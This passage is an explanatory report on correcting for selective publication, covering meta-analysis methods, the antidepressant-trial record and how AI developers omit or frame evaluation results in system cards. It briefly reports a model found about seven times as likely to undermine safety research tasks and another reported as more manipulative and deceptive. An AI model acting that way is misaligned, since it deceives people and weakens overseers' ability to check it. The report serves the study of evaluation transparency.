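# Correcting for selective publication of AI developers' evaluation results

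## How does selective publication distort a pooled estimate?

AI developers test their models before release and publish some of the results. An evaluation is a test that gives a model a score, such as the share of tasks it solves or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Developers report evaluations in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also describes its safety measures. Regulators and outside researchers use the published scores to judge how dangerous the model may be, without seeing the results the developer left out.

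Medicine, psychology and economics faced the same problem much earlier. Journals in those fields publish only some studies, and the published ones tend to show larger effects than the unpublished ones. Statisticians have developed methods to detect and correct for this. All of them start from the ordinary way of combining studies when none are missing.

### Estimates and how to pool them

An estimate is a number computed from a sample to approximate a quantity nobody can observe directly. If a model solves 60 of 100 test tasks, 0.60 is an estimate of the share it would solve among all tasks of that kind. A different 100 tasks would have produced a slightly different share. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to the finite sample. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.05 here. Quadrupling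 the number of tasks would halve the standard error.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, assuming the hypothesis being tested is true. That hypothesis is usually that the true effect is zero. A researcher divides the estimate by its standard error to get a z-statistic. A z-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for "statistically significant". This threshold is arbitrary, but it has influenced which studies are published.

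Meta-analysis combines the estimates of several studies into one. The standard method is a weighted average, in which, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. This choice makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Write $y_i$ for the estimate of study $i$ and $s_i$ for its standard error. If every study measures one common true value, the pooled estimate and its standard error are

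$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum y_i / s_i^2}{\sum 1/s_i^2}, \qquad SE(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/s_i^2}}.$$

Take three invented drug trials, A, B and C. Each reports the difference between treated and untreated patients, in standard deviations.

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | p-value | Weight, one true value | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 17% | 28% |
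| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 67% | 44% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 17% | 28% |

Trial B is the largest, so it has the smallest standard error. Its raw weight is 1/0.01 = 100, compared with 25 for each of the others. The pooled effect is (25 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.30) / 150 = 0.22, with a standard error of 0.08.

The assumption of one common value is often implausible. Trials recruit different patients and use different doses, so the true effect itself may vary from one to the next. Statisticians call this real variation, over and above sampling error, heterogeneity. The random-effects model allows for it by supposing that each study has its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The target is now the mean of that distribution, and the formula changes in one place:

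$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum y_i / (s_i^2 + \tau^2)}{\sum 1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)}, \qquad SE(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)}}.$$

The analyst has to estimate $\tau^2$ from the data. The simplest recipe, named after DerSimonian and Laird, appears in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis*. It begins with $Q$, the sum of squared distances between each study and the common-value average, each multiplied by the study's weight $w_i = 1/s_i^2$. With $k$ studies and no heterogeneity, $Q$ should come out near $k-1$. The recipe turns any excess into a variance:

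$$\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right\}.$$

For the three trials, $Q$ is 5.2, where chance alone would give about 2, so $\tau^2$ is (5.2 − 2)/75, or 0.043. Adding this $\tau^2$ to every variance evens out the weights, so the small trials count for more. The pooled effect rises to 0.30, its standard error nearly doubles, to 0.15, and the p-value goes from 0.008 under the common-value assumption to 0.052. Three studies are too few to estimate $\tau^2$ reliably, as Deeks and colleagues warn, but they show how the formula behaves.

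### Which kinds of selection bias the mean

If trial B, the largest, is never published, a reader who pools A and C gets 0.45 under either formula. The random-effects p-value drops from 0.052 to 0.003 and the estimate of $\tau^2$ shrinks from 0.043 to 0.005, so the evidence looks both stronger and more consistent.

Whether this counts as bias depends on why B is missing. If a fire destroyed its records, the error is due to chance, and over many such accidents the errors would cancel out. They would not cancel out if sponsors shelved studies like B because their effects were small. Publication bias is the distortion that occurs when a result's value affects whether it is published.

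In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) model every study, published or not, as having a true effect and a result, and each result as having some probability of being published. Selection reweights the distribution of results by that probability. If the probability is the same for all results, the weights cancel, so a journal that publishes one study in twenty at random does not bias the average.

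Suppose a journal prints every significant result and one in ten of the rest, and the true effect equals one standard error. Only about 17% of all studies will reach significance, but they will make up about 67% of those published. The average published result will be 1.88 standard errors, nearly double the true effect. Pooling more of these studies does not reduce this bias. The standard error of the pooled estimate shrinks while the average stays near 1.88, so readers become more confident in an estimate that is too high.

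The same journal's selection does not bias the average if the true effect is zero, because large positive and large negative results are then published equally often. But a 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), which should contain the true effect 95% of the time, does so in only about 66% of the published studies. Selection on the result therefore always distorts the published record, but it shifts the mean only when it is asymmetric around the true value.

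*Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model* (Duan, Piao and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which larger studies are more likely to be published and a single correlation, $\rho$, links a study's chance of publication to its sampling error. If $\rho$ is zero, the ordinary random-effects analysis estimates both the mean and the heterogeneity correctly, however strongly publication depends on size. Otherwise, both estimates are biased.

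Selection that ignores results leaves a pooled estimate unbiased only if true effects do not vary systematically with whatever drives the selection. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.5 in hospital patients and 0.1 in outpatients, researchers run equal numbers of trials on each, and journals publish only the hospital trials. The published average is then 0.5, while the average over all trials is 0.3, even though no editor looked at a result. The published average is still a good estimate for hospital patients, so the analyst need only label it that way. Andrews and Kasy handle such cases by conditioning on study characteristics, which works as long as the analyst can observe them.

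Selective publication also makes the choice between the two pooling formulas matter more. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so selection on significance leaves published small studies with exaggerated results. Random-effects weights give small studies more influence than common-value weights do, and Deeks and colleagues point out that this makes the bias worse. The common-value formula is less affected, but its assumption fails whenever the true effect varies between studies.

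Kicinski (2013), in *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses*, examined 49 large meta-analyses from four leading medical journals and estimated that significant results in the expected direction had a better chance of inclusion in 42 of them, and more than double the chance in 16. The evidence was strong in only 10 of the 28 that covered clinical trials. For experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than thirty times as likely to be published. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, extracted data from about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics report only null findings in their abstracts. They infer that significant results are ten to a hundred times more likely to enter the published record. That range is less reliable than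 the 2% figure because it depends on a model of unobserved studies.

### The antidepressant trials

Measuring the distortion directly requires the unpublished results as well as the published ones, and the unpublished results are rarely available. They were available for antidepressants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register in advance every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, and to report the results using the methods they specified beforehand. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

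| FDA's judgement | Trials | In print, agreeing with the FDA | In print as positive, against the FDA | Not in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journal articles presented 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) as positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The pooled effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the journals inflated it by 32%. They gave a higher estimate for every drug, by 11% to 69%.

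By the FDA's numbers, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Trial size does not explain which trials were published. The median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished one had 146, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dropping the unpublished trials raises the pooled effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The further rise to 0.41 comes from published trials whose numbers changed in print. Eleven articles presented a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of them omitted the disappointing primary outcome, and the other two played it down. So roughly 0.04 of the 0.10 inflation comes from how published trials were reported, and a correction that only fills in missing trials is not designed to address it.

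Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies held the unpublished trials back or journals rejected them. Each drug still beat placebo when they pooled all its trials, but the published literature overstated how much the drugs help.

The 2022 update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published openly as non-positive, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive message. Journals therefore reported 47% of the non-positive trials faithfully, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is the update's count, 4 of 37 trials; the 2008 article counted 3 of 36.) The pooled effect was 0.29 in the journals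 and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

With a stricter rule about which doses to include, the gap closed, at 0.33 in both sources. But that rule keeps only doses that the FDA clearly approved, and the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so the rule itself selects on results. The improvement in reporting still looks real. It followed the introduction of public trial registries and a 2007 US law that made registration compulsory, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

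### From drug trials to system cards

An analyst can use a score from a system card to estimate risk in two ways. The simpler is to compare it with a hazard threshold, the score above which a developer treats a model as having a dangerous capability. The other is to multiply it by the expected number of attempts, so any bias in the score biases the estimate of harm by the same proportion. Suppose a system card reports that a model completed 4% of simulated break-ins to a computer network, and the analyst expects 500 criminals a year to attempt real ones with its help. If the simulation is a fair guide, the analyst should expect 20 successes. But if the developer ran the test several times and the average over all runs was 8%, the analyst should have expected 40.

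The direction of the bias is harder to guess for AI evaluations than for medical trials. A drug company wants its trials to show an effect, but an AI developer may want a high score on programming and a low one on break-ins, which would give it reason to omit low programming scores and high break-in scores. Incentives alone do not establish what developers leave out, and selection can run against expectation even in academic work. In a literature on deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy found that studies without a significant effect seemed more likely to be included, though their data were too noisy to rule out no selection at all. Assuming the usual direction when correcting for selection could move a hazard estimate the wrong way.

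Outsiders do not know which evaluations a developer ran. Andrews and Kasy distinguish three situations. In the best one, the analyst has the unpublished results too, as Turner and colleagues did. In the next, the analyst knows that unpublished studies exist, perhaps from a register, but not what they found. In the worst, the analyst sees only the published results and does not know how many others there were. Someone reading a system card is normally in this last situation.

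Knowing how many evaluations a developer ran narrows the possible range for the average of all its scores. Suppose a developer publishes scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If outsiders know that it ran five evaluations, the average of all five must be between 0.18 and 0.58. If it might have run a hundred, the average could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.98. Published results alone cannot show how many evaluations were run. Andrews and Kasy prove that such data can reveal at most the relative chances of publication. A developer that publishes all its flattering results and a tenth of the others leaves the same kind of record as one that publishes a tenth of its flattering results and a hundredth of the others.

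In AI evaluation, the unit to count is unclear. A developer may run the same test on several model variants (versions it trains before choosing which to release). It may also vary the elicitation for each variant, meaning the effort to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Each combination produces a score that could have gone into the system card. In drug research the unit is clear, since a trial has a protocol and a list of patients.

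Andrews and Kasy's model treats each study's publication as a separate draw, which is a reasonable simplification for thousands of authors and dozens of journals. Turner and colleagues doubted in 2022 that this held for drug companies, since a company with a publication strategy does not decide on its trials one at a time. When an AI developer writes a system card, it likewise decides on a whole batch of results at once.

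## What do AI developers leave out of their published evaluations?

Before a score appears in a system card, the developer decides which evaluations to run, how much effort to put into elicitation, which model variant to test, which results to write up and in what form, and whether to publish a document at all. Any of these decisions can introduce selection. The corrections used in medicine were designed for a narrower case, in which a study produced a result that was never published. In AI evaluation, the developer may never have produced the missing result, or may have produced several versions and published only one.

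### Where selection enters

The choice of which tests to run matters most for expensive ones, such as human uplift trials, which compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers published about their flagship models. Anthropic ran two uplift trials in biology for Claude Opus 4.6 but reported none for its successor, Opus 4.7, although it still listed such trials as part of its general process. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since the system card for GPT-5. Some developers left out whole subjects. The institute found nothing from OpenAI on manipulation for GPT-5.5, and nothing from xAI on automated AI research for Grok 4.1.

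Weak elicitation lowers a score even if nobody hides anything. AI Lab Watch, a blog about developers' safety practices, collected cases in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gain from better elicitation was therefore ten times the gain from the newer model. Other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model had no dangerous hacking ability was still correct, but its tests could not support it. The blogger admits to cherry-picking these cases, so they show how much elicitation can change a score but are weak evidence of how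 often it does.

Results depend on which variant of a model is tested, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters. Testing without these safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or tricking it into complying, while testing with them estimates what an ordinary user gets. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the main developers had published about dangerous capabilities in their 2024 models, and found that only OpenAI gave detailed results both with and without safeguards.

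| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed scores | Detailed scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether scores crossed thresholds, for a "low-refusal" variant | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical and biological risk, variant unclear | The same sentence |
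| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | Nothing | A brief test of compliance with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Practice had improved by 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists tests of variants with few or no refusals, in at least some subjects, for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It lists no such tests by Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google gave outside testers access with safety filters off. Google also changed that model after the final round of safety evaluations, and described the changes in its documentation. Some developers have also selected flattering results by testing several private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, and publishing only the best.

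A single test run can yield very different scores, depending on how many attempts per task are counted. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts. If a model solves a task on 15% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. A risk analyst needs the score for several attempts if an attacker can easily try again and recognise a success, and the score for one attempt otherwise.

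The format of the questions can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1. OpenAI used a version in which a model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's choice of format looks like bad luck rather than concealment.

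Developers sometimes leave out the context needed to interpret a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Anthropic gave no number for Claude Opus 4's performance on three simulated computer networks, and wrote only that it did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already broken into two of them.

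A developer can also publish a bad result where few readers will notice it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding but, in Simula's judgement, placed it under a reassuring headline. OpenAI documented comparable regressions in GPT-5.5. Anthropic also stopped disclosing some details of contamination (test questions that had leaked into the training data), though it still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google.

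Developers can also leave out findings by outside testers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their system cards include about such tests. OpenAI's outside testers also need its approval to publish results of tests done before a model's release.

Some developers publish nothing that readers could check for selective reporting. The institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. It found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

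### What the surveys find

Developers publish capability scores more readily than safety scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on well-known capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. According to the trade publication AI News, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and fairness benchmarks that Stanford tracked. Missing scores prevent readers from comparing models, but they don't prove that a developer ignored safety, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish many results from their own tests.

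The same imbalance appears among AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public material on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, and four developers sent substantive comments. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

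In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer described developers as "much more forthcoming" about capabilities. The counts support a milder claim. Only nine agents had published capability benchmarks and at most five had published internal safety results, so most developers published neither. The researchers also set out to record tests of the agent, not of the model underneath it. That is reasonable because an agent's tools and memory affect what it does, but an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still count among the 25 without published internal safety results.

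In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the detail in evaluations of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 sources that appeared later, 152 of them entirely by third parties. The scale ran from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62.

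Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers searched for third-party work topic by topic, so nearly every source they found had an evaluation to score, but a developer's report received a zero for each topic the developer skipped. The 0.72 figure is still informative on its own, because it means the typical entry was somewhere between nothing and a vague mention.

In their data, developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The earlier figure rests on only four models, and the mix of developers changed in between, but detail also fell within single companies. Meta received full marks on bias for its first three language models in the data, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and either 0 or 1 for each of the next four. It received full marks on environmental costs for all but one of the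 seven, so it was clearly able to document its models but reported less on bias.

Reporting on dangerous capabilities may instead have become more detailed over time. Reed and colleagues had that impression, though they examined only three reports, all from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each chemical and biological test against STREAM, a reporting standard developed with experts from government, universities and AI companies. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. In particular, no developer included an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

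For any single test, the Gemini report partly or fully met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so a typical report would probably have met fewer criteria. The developers wrote both reports before STREAM existed. The comparison measures how much detail is missing about published tests, not how many tests went unpublished.

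Readers can seldom check a score against a second source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Most results (96.5%) lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and a third party had reported, third parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

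### Which way the bias runs

Developers may want high scores on evaluations of general ability, which helps to sell a model, and low scores on evaluations of dangerous ability, which makes releasing it harder to justify. A low rate of refusing harmful requests is also embarrassing. If developers followed these incentives, the published record would overstate general ability and refusal rates, and understate dangerous ability.

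| Score | Flattering value | Published average | Effect on a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, such as programming | High | Too high | Too high, if the analyst infers danger from general ability |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Low | Too low | Too low |
| Share of harmful requests refused | High | Too high | Too low |

The last two errors compound each other. Suppose a model would complete a dangerous task 40% of the time without safeguards, and with safeguards it refuses 90% of requests for help with that task. A request then succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. If the developer publishes figures of 30% and 95%, an analyst who uses them gets 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and underestimates the risk by more than half, although the figures are off by only 10 and 5 percentage points.

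Developers do publish some results that look bad for them. Meta reported that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more manipulative and more deceptive than before. Anthropic publicised its Mythos model's ability to find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Strong hacking results worry governments but also impress customers who want to secure their own software, so it is unclear whether developers have more reason to publish them or withhold them.

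A developer probably gains most from a slightly lower hazard score when the model is close to a hazard threshold, because crossing it triggers extra safeguards or delays. Once the developer has accepted that a model is above the threshold and has added the safeguards, as Meta did, an even higher score makes little difference to the developer. Researchers face the same pressure around a p-value of 0.05, but everyone knows where that line is, while a hazard threshold is often a matter of judgement. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI has indicative thresholds but used them internally when Reed and colleagues wrote.

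### Reasons for leaving a result out

Some omissions are deliberate. In September 2025, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed people who develop or evaluate models, or help to govern the organisations that build them. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that their company downplays bias in the current political climate. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers do not treat them as representative. The first remark was about companies in general, so it is evidence of what an insider believes about the industry rather than an admission about their own company.

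A more ordinary reason is a lack of staff and time. Interviewees complained of a shortage of research staff and of how long it takes to design an evaluation where no good one exists, which is the case for much of privacy and labour conditions. Developers who skip a test for these reasons do so regardless of its result, so the omission biases an average only if tests that take more staff and time give systematically different results from those that take less. Such a difference is possible in biology, where Google supported laboratory trials because it was unsure how well text-based tests of biological knowledge reflect real-world risk.

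Developers may also retire tests that have become too easy. Anthropic reported with Opus 4.7 that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. It still published a score of 96% on one set. It is sensible to retire a saturated test because it no longer distinguishes between models, but doing so removes the highest scores from later system cards.

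Publishing a result can help an attacker, for instance by identifying a model that is unusually good at producing hazardous information. This is the most respectable reason for withholding a result, but it may also bias the published record most directly. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends which details of biological tests to publish, which to share with trusted experts, and which to keep private. For several kinds of information, the advice depends on the outcome. If a test indicates that a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only the overall level of risk. Some of the experts the forum consulted want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability.

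This is publication bias in the strict sense, and it can happen without bad faith. An analyst who averaged the detailed biology scores published under such a policy would be averaging mostly the reassuring ones. But if the developer announces that a model is above the threshold, the analyst at least knows that a high score exists and roughly the lowest it could be, which is much better than not knowing that anyone ran the test.

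Some results are missing because the developer never ran the test, not because it withheld the score. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." If a developer never ran a test, there is no hidden score for a statistical correction to recover, and the analyst has no measurement of the danger that the test covers. But a developer that expects a bad score, perhaps because an earlier variant did badly, may decide not to run the test again. The gap then depends on the likely result, almost as if the developer had suppressed a score.

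Public documents rarely show which of these happened. Staufer and colleagues therefore recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. Asking the developer helps. Z.ai, a Chinese company, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the institute found no public mention of such testing and could not say whether any took place. OpenAI confirmed that some testing had taken place but the findings stayed private. It said that some testers prefer this, including the US and British government institutes for some of their work.

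## What can funnel plots and trim-and-fill detect?

Readers can look for signs of missing results in the published ones. Selecting results for statistical significance exaggerates the published effects of small studies most, so the oldest methods for detecting publication bias check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.

### The funnel plot

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. Analysts usually reverse the vertical axis, so the largest studies sit at the top. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) describes the shape to expect without bias or heterogeneity. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom, large ones cluster near the true value at the top, and the points form a symmetrical inverted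 funnel.

Take nine invented trials of a drug whose true effect is 0.30 standard deviations. Journals publish only those with a z-statistic above 1.96.

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | z | In print? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | No |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 2.6 | Yes |
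| 7 | -0.05 | 0.25 | -0.2 | No |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 9 | -0.20 | 0.30 | -0.7 | No |

All nine trials balance around a pooled effect of 0.30, calculated with the common-value formula. The three unpublished trials are small and unfavourable, so they would have appeared in the lower left of the plot. Without them, that corner is empty, the funnel leans to the right, and the pooled effect rises to 0.36.

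The gap is easy to see here because the table lists the missing trials. Sterne and colleagues report that, with real data, researchers were poor at spotting publication bias by eye.

### Egger's regression

In 1997 Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues, in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, proposed measuring the lean with a regression. They divided each estimate $y_i$ by its standard error $s_i$ to get its z-statistic, and fitted a straight line to the z-statistics against precision, which is 1 divided by the standard error:

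$$\frac{y_i}{s_i} = a + b \cdot \frac{1}{s_i}.$$

A tiny trial has a precision near zero. Without selection, its z-statistic should also be near zero on average, because its standard error is much larger than any effect. The line then passes through the origin, so the intercept $a$ is zero, and the slope $b$ estimates the drug's effect. The line fitted to all nine invented trials has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.30$. The six published trials have z-statistics between 2 and 3 whatever their size, so the line through them is almost flat and meets the vertical axis at $a = 2.5$.

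Multiplying the equation by $s_i$ gives $y_i = b + a s_i$, the form most recent papers use. The original intercept, $a$, is now the coefficient on the standard error and measures how steeply effects rise as studies get smaller. The economists Doucouliagos and Stanley suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a coefficient below 1 in absolute value indicates little to modest selection. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026) applies this rule to research on company boards.

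Some analysts also use $b$, the predicted effect in an infinitely large study, as a corrected estimate. In the invented example, $b$ is 0.03, which is much further from the true effect of 0.30 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.36. Sterne and colleagues doubt that this kind of extrapolation is widely applicable, because it is hard to tell whether bias, heterogeneity or chance produced the slope.

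To check their test, Egger and colleagues found eight meta-analyses that could be compared with a single, later large trial of the same treatment. In four cases, the large trial disagreed with the meta-analysis by showing a smaller benefit, and the test flagged three of these four meta-analyses. It flagged none of the four that agreed with the large trial. This is encouraging, but eight cases are not many. When the researchers applied the test to 75 other meta-analyses, it flagged 38% of those from leading medical journals and 13% of those from the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews of health care.

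They counted a result as significant at p < 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, because most meta-analyses contain too few trials to give the test much chance of detecting real asymmetry. Sterne and colleagues advise against running it on fewer than ten studies, and warn that the minimum may be well above ten if the studies are very heterogeneous. Reviewers still follow this rule. For example, *Efficacy of silver modified atraumatic restorative treatment (SMART) versus atraumatic restorative treatment*, a 2026 review of treatments for decay in children's teeth, included six studies and ran no formal test, although its plot was somewhat lopsided.

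Publication bias can also go undetected when there are many studies. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) simulated 300 estimates and then removed 118 of them in a way that imitated publication bias. The funnel plot of the remaining 182 showed no clear asymmetry, and Egger's test gave p = 0.21. The paper's explanation is that the gaps are spread over a two-dimensional area, which dilutes the signal. A p-value above 0.1 from Egger's test is therefore weak evidence that no estimates are missing.

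### Other causes of asymmetry

A significant result is also hard to interpret, because small studies can differ from large ones for several reasons besides selection. The most important is heterogeneity that is correlated with study size. For example, early, small trials may recruit high-risk patients, who have more to gain from a treatment, and large trials may deliver the treatment less thoroughly. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), replying to Egger and colleagues under the same title, *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, argued that true heterogeneity probably explained the asymmetry in a funnel plot.

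Small trials also tend to have weaker methods, which can exaggerate effects. For some measures the standard error depends mathematically on the estimate, so the two are correlated even if every study gets published. And some plots are lopsided by chance.

Such causes can trigger the test even where selection is unlikely. Journals accept registered replication reports based on their introduction and methods, before anyone knows the results, so there should be little or no selection. Yet Egger's regression indicated publication bias in 9 of 28 sets of these reports, according to Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022), in *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*. Even at the lenient significance threshold of 0.1, chance would account for only about three. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) says that tests of this kind detect a pattern that is "merely consistent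 with publication bias".

A contour-enhanced funnel plot helps to distinguish between explanations for asymmetry. The analyst shades the areas where a result would have a p-value below 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. If studies seem to be missing where results are not significant, selection is a plausible cause. If they seem to be missing where results would have been significant and favorable to their authors, the cause is probably something else.

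Sterne and colleagues illustrate this with magnesium infusions after heart attacks. Small trials suggested that magnesium saved lives, but a very large later trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The funnel plot is clearly lopsided, but many of the favourable small trials were not significant, so selection on significance cannot fully explain the asymmetry. Flawed methods in the small trials, or improvements in ordinary care before the large one, might also have contributed. The pooled result depends on the formula used. The common-value formula gives ISIS-4 90% of the weight and shows no benefit, while the random-effects formula lets the small trials dominate and shows a benefit.

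### Trim-and-fill

Funnel plots and Egger's test only detect asymmetry. Trim-and-fill, which the statisticians Duval and Tweedie introduced in 2000, also gives a corrected estimate. It assumes that the missing studies are those with the most extreme results on one side of the plot. *The trim-and-fill method for publication bias* (Shi and Lin, 2019) describes the procedure, which works as follows for the six published trials.

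1. Pool the published trials, which gives 0.356, and measure each trial's distance from this centre.
2. Rank the distances by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the trials on the right. Trials 3, 4, 6 and 8 lie to the right, with ranks 1, 4, 5 and 6, so the total, $T$, is 16.
3. Estimate the number of missing trials. The ranks of six trials add up to 21, and in a symmetrical plot about half of that, 10.5, would fall on each side. The most common formula converts the excess into a count, rounded to a whole number:

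$$L_0 = \frac{4T - n(n+1)}{2n-1} = \frac{64 - 42}{11} = 2.$$

4. Trim that many trials from the right, taking the most extreme first. Without trials 6 and 8, the centre moves to 0.319.
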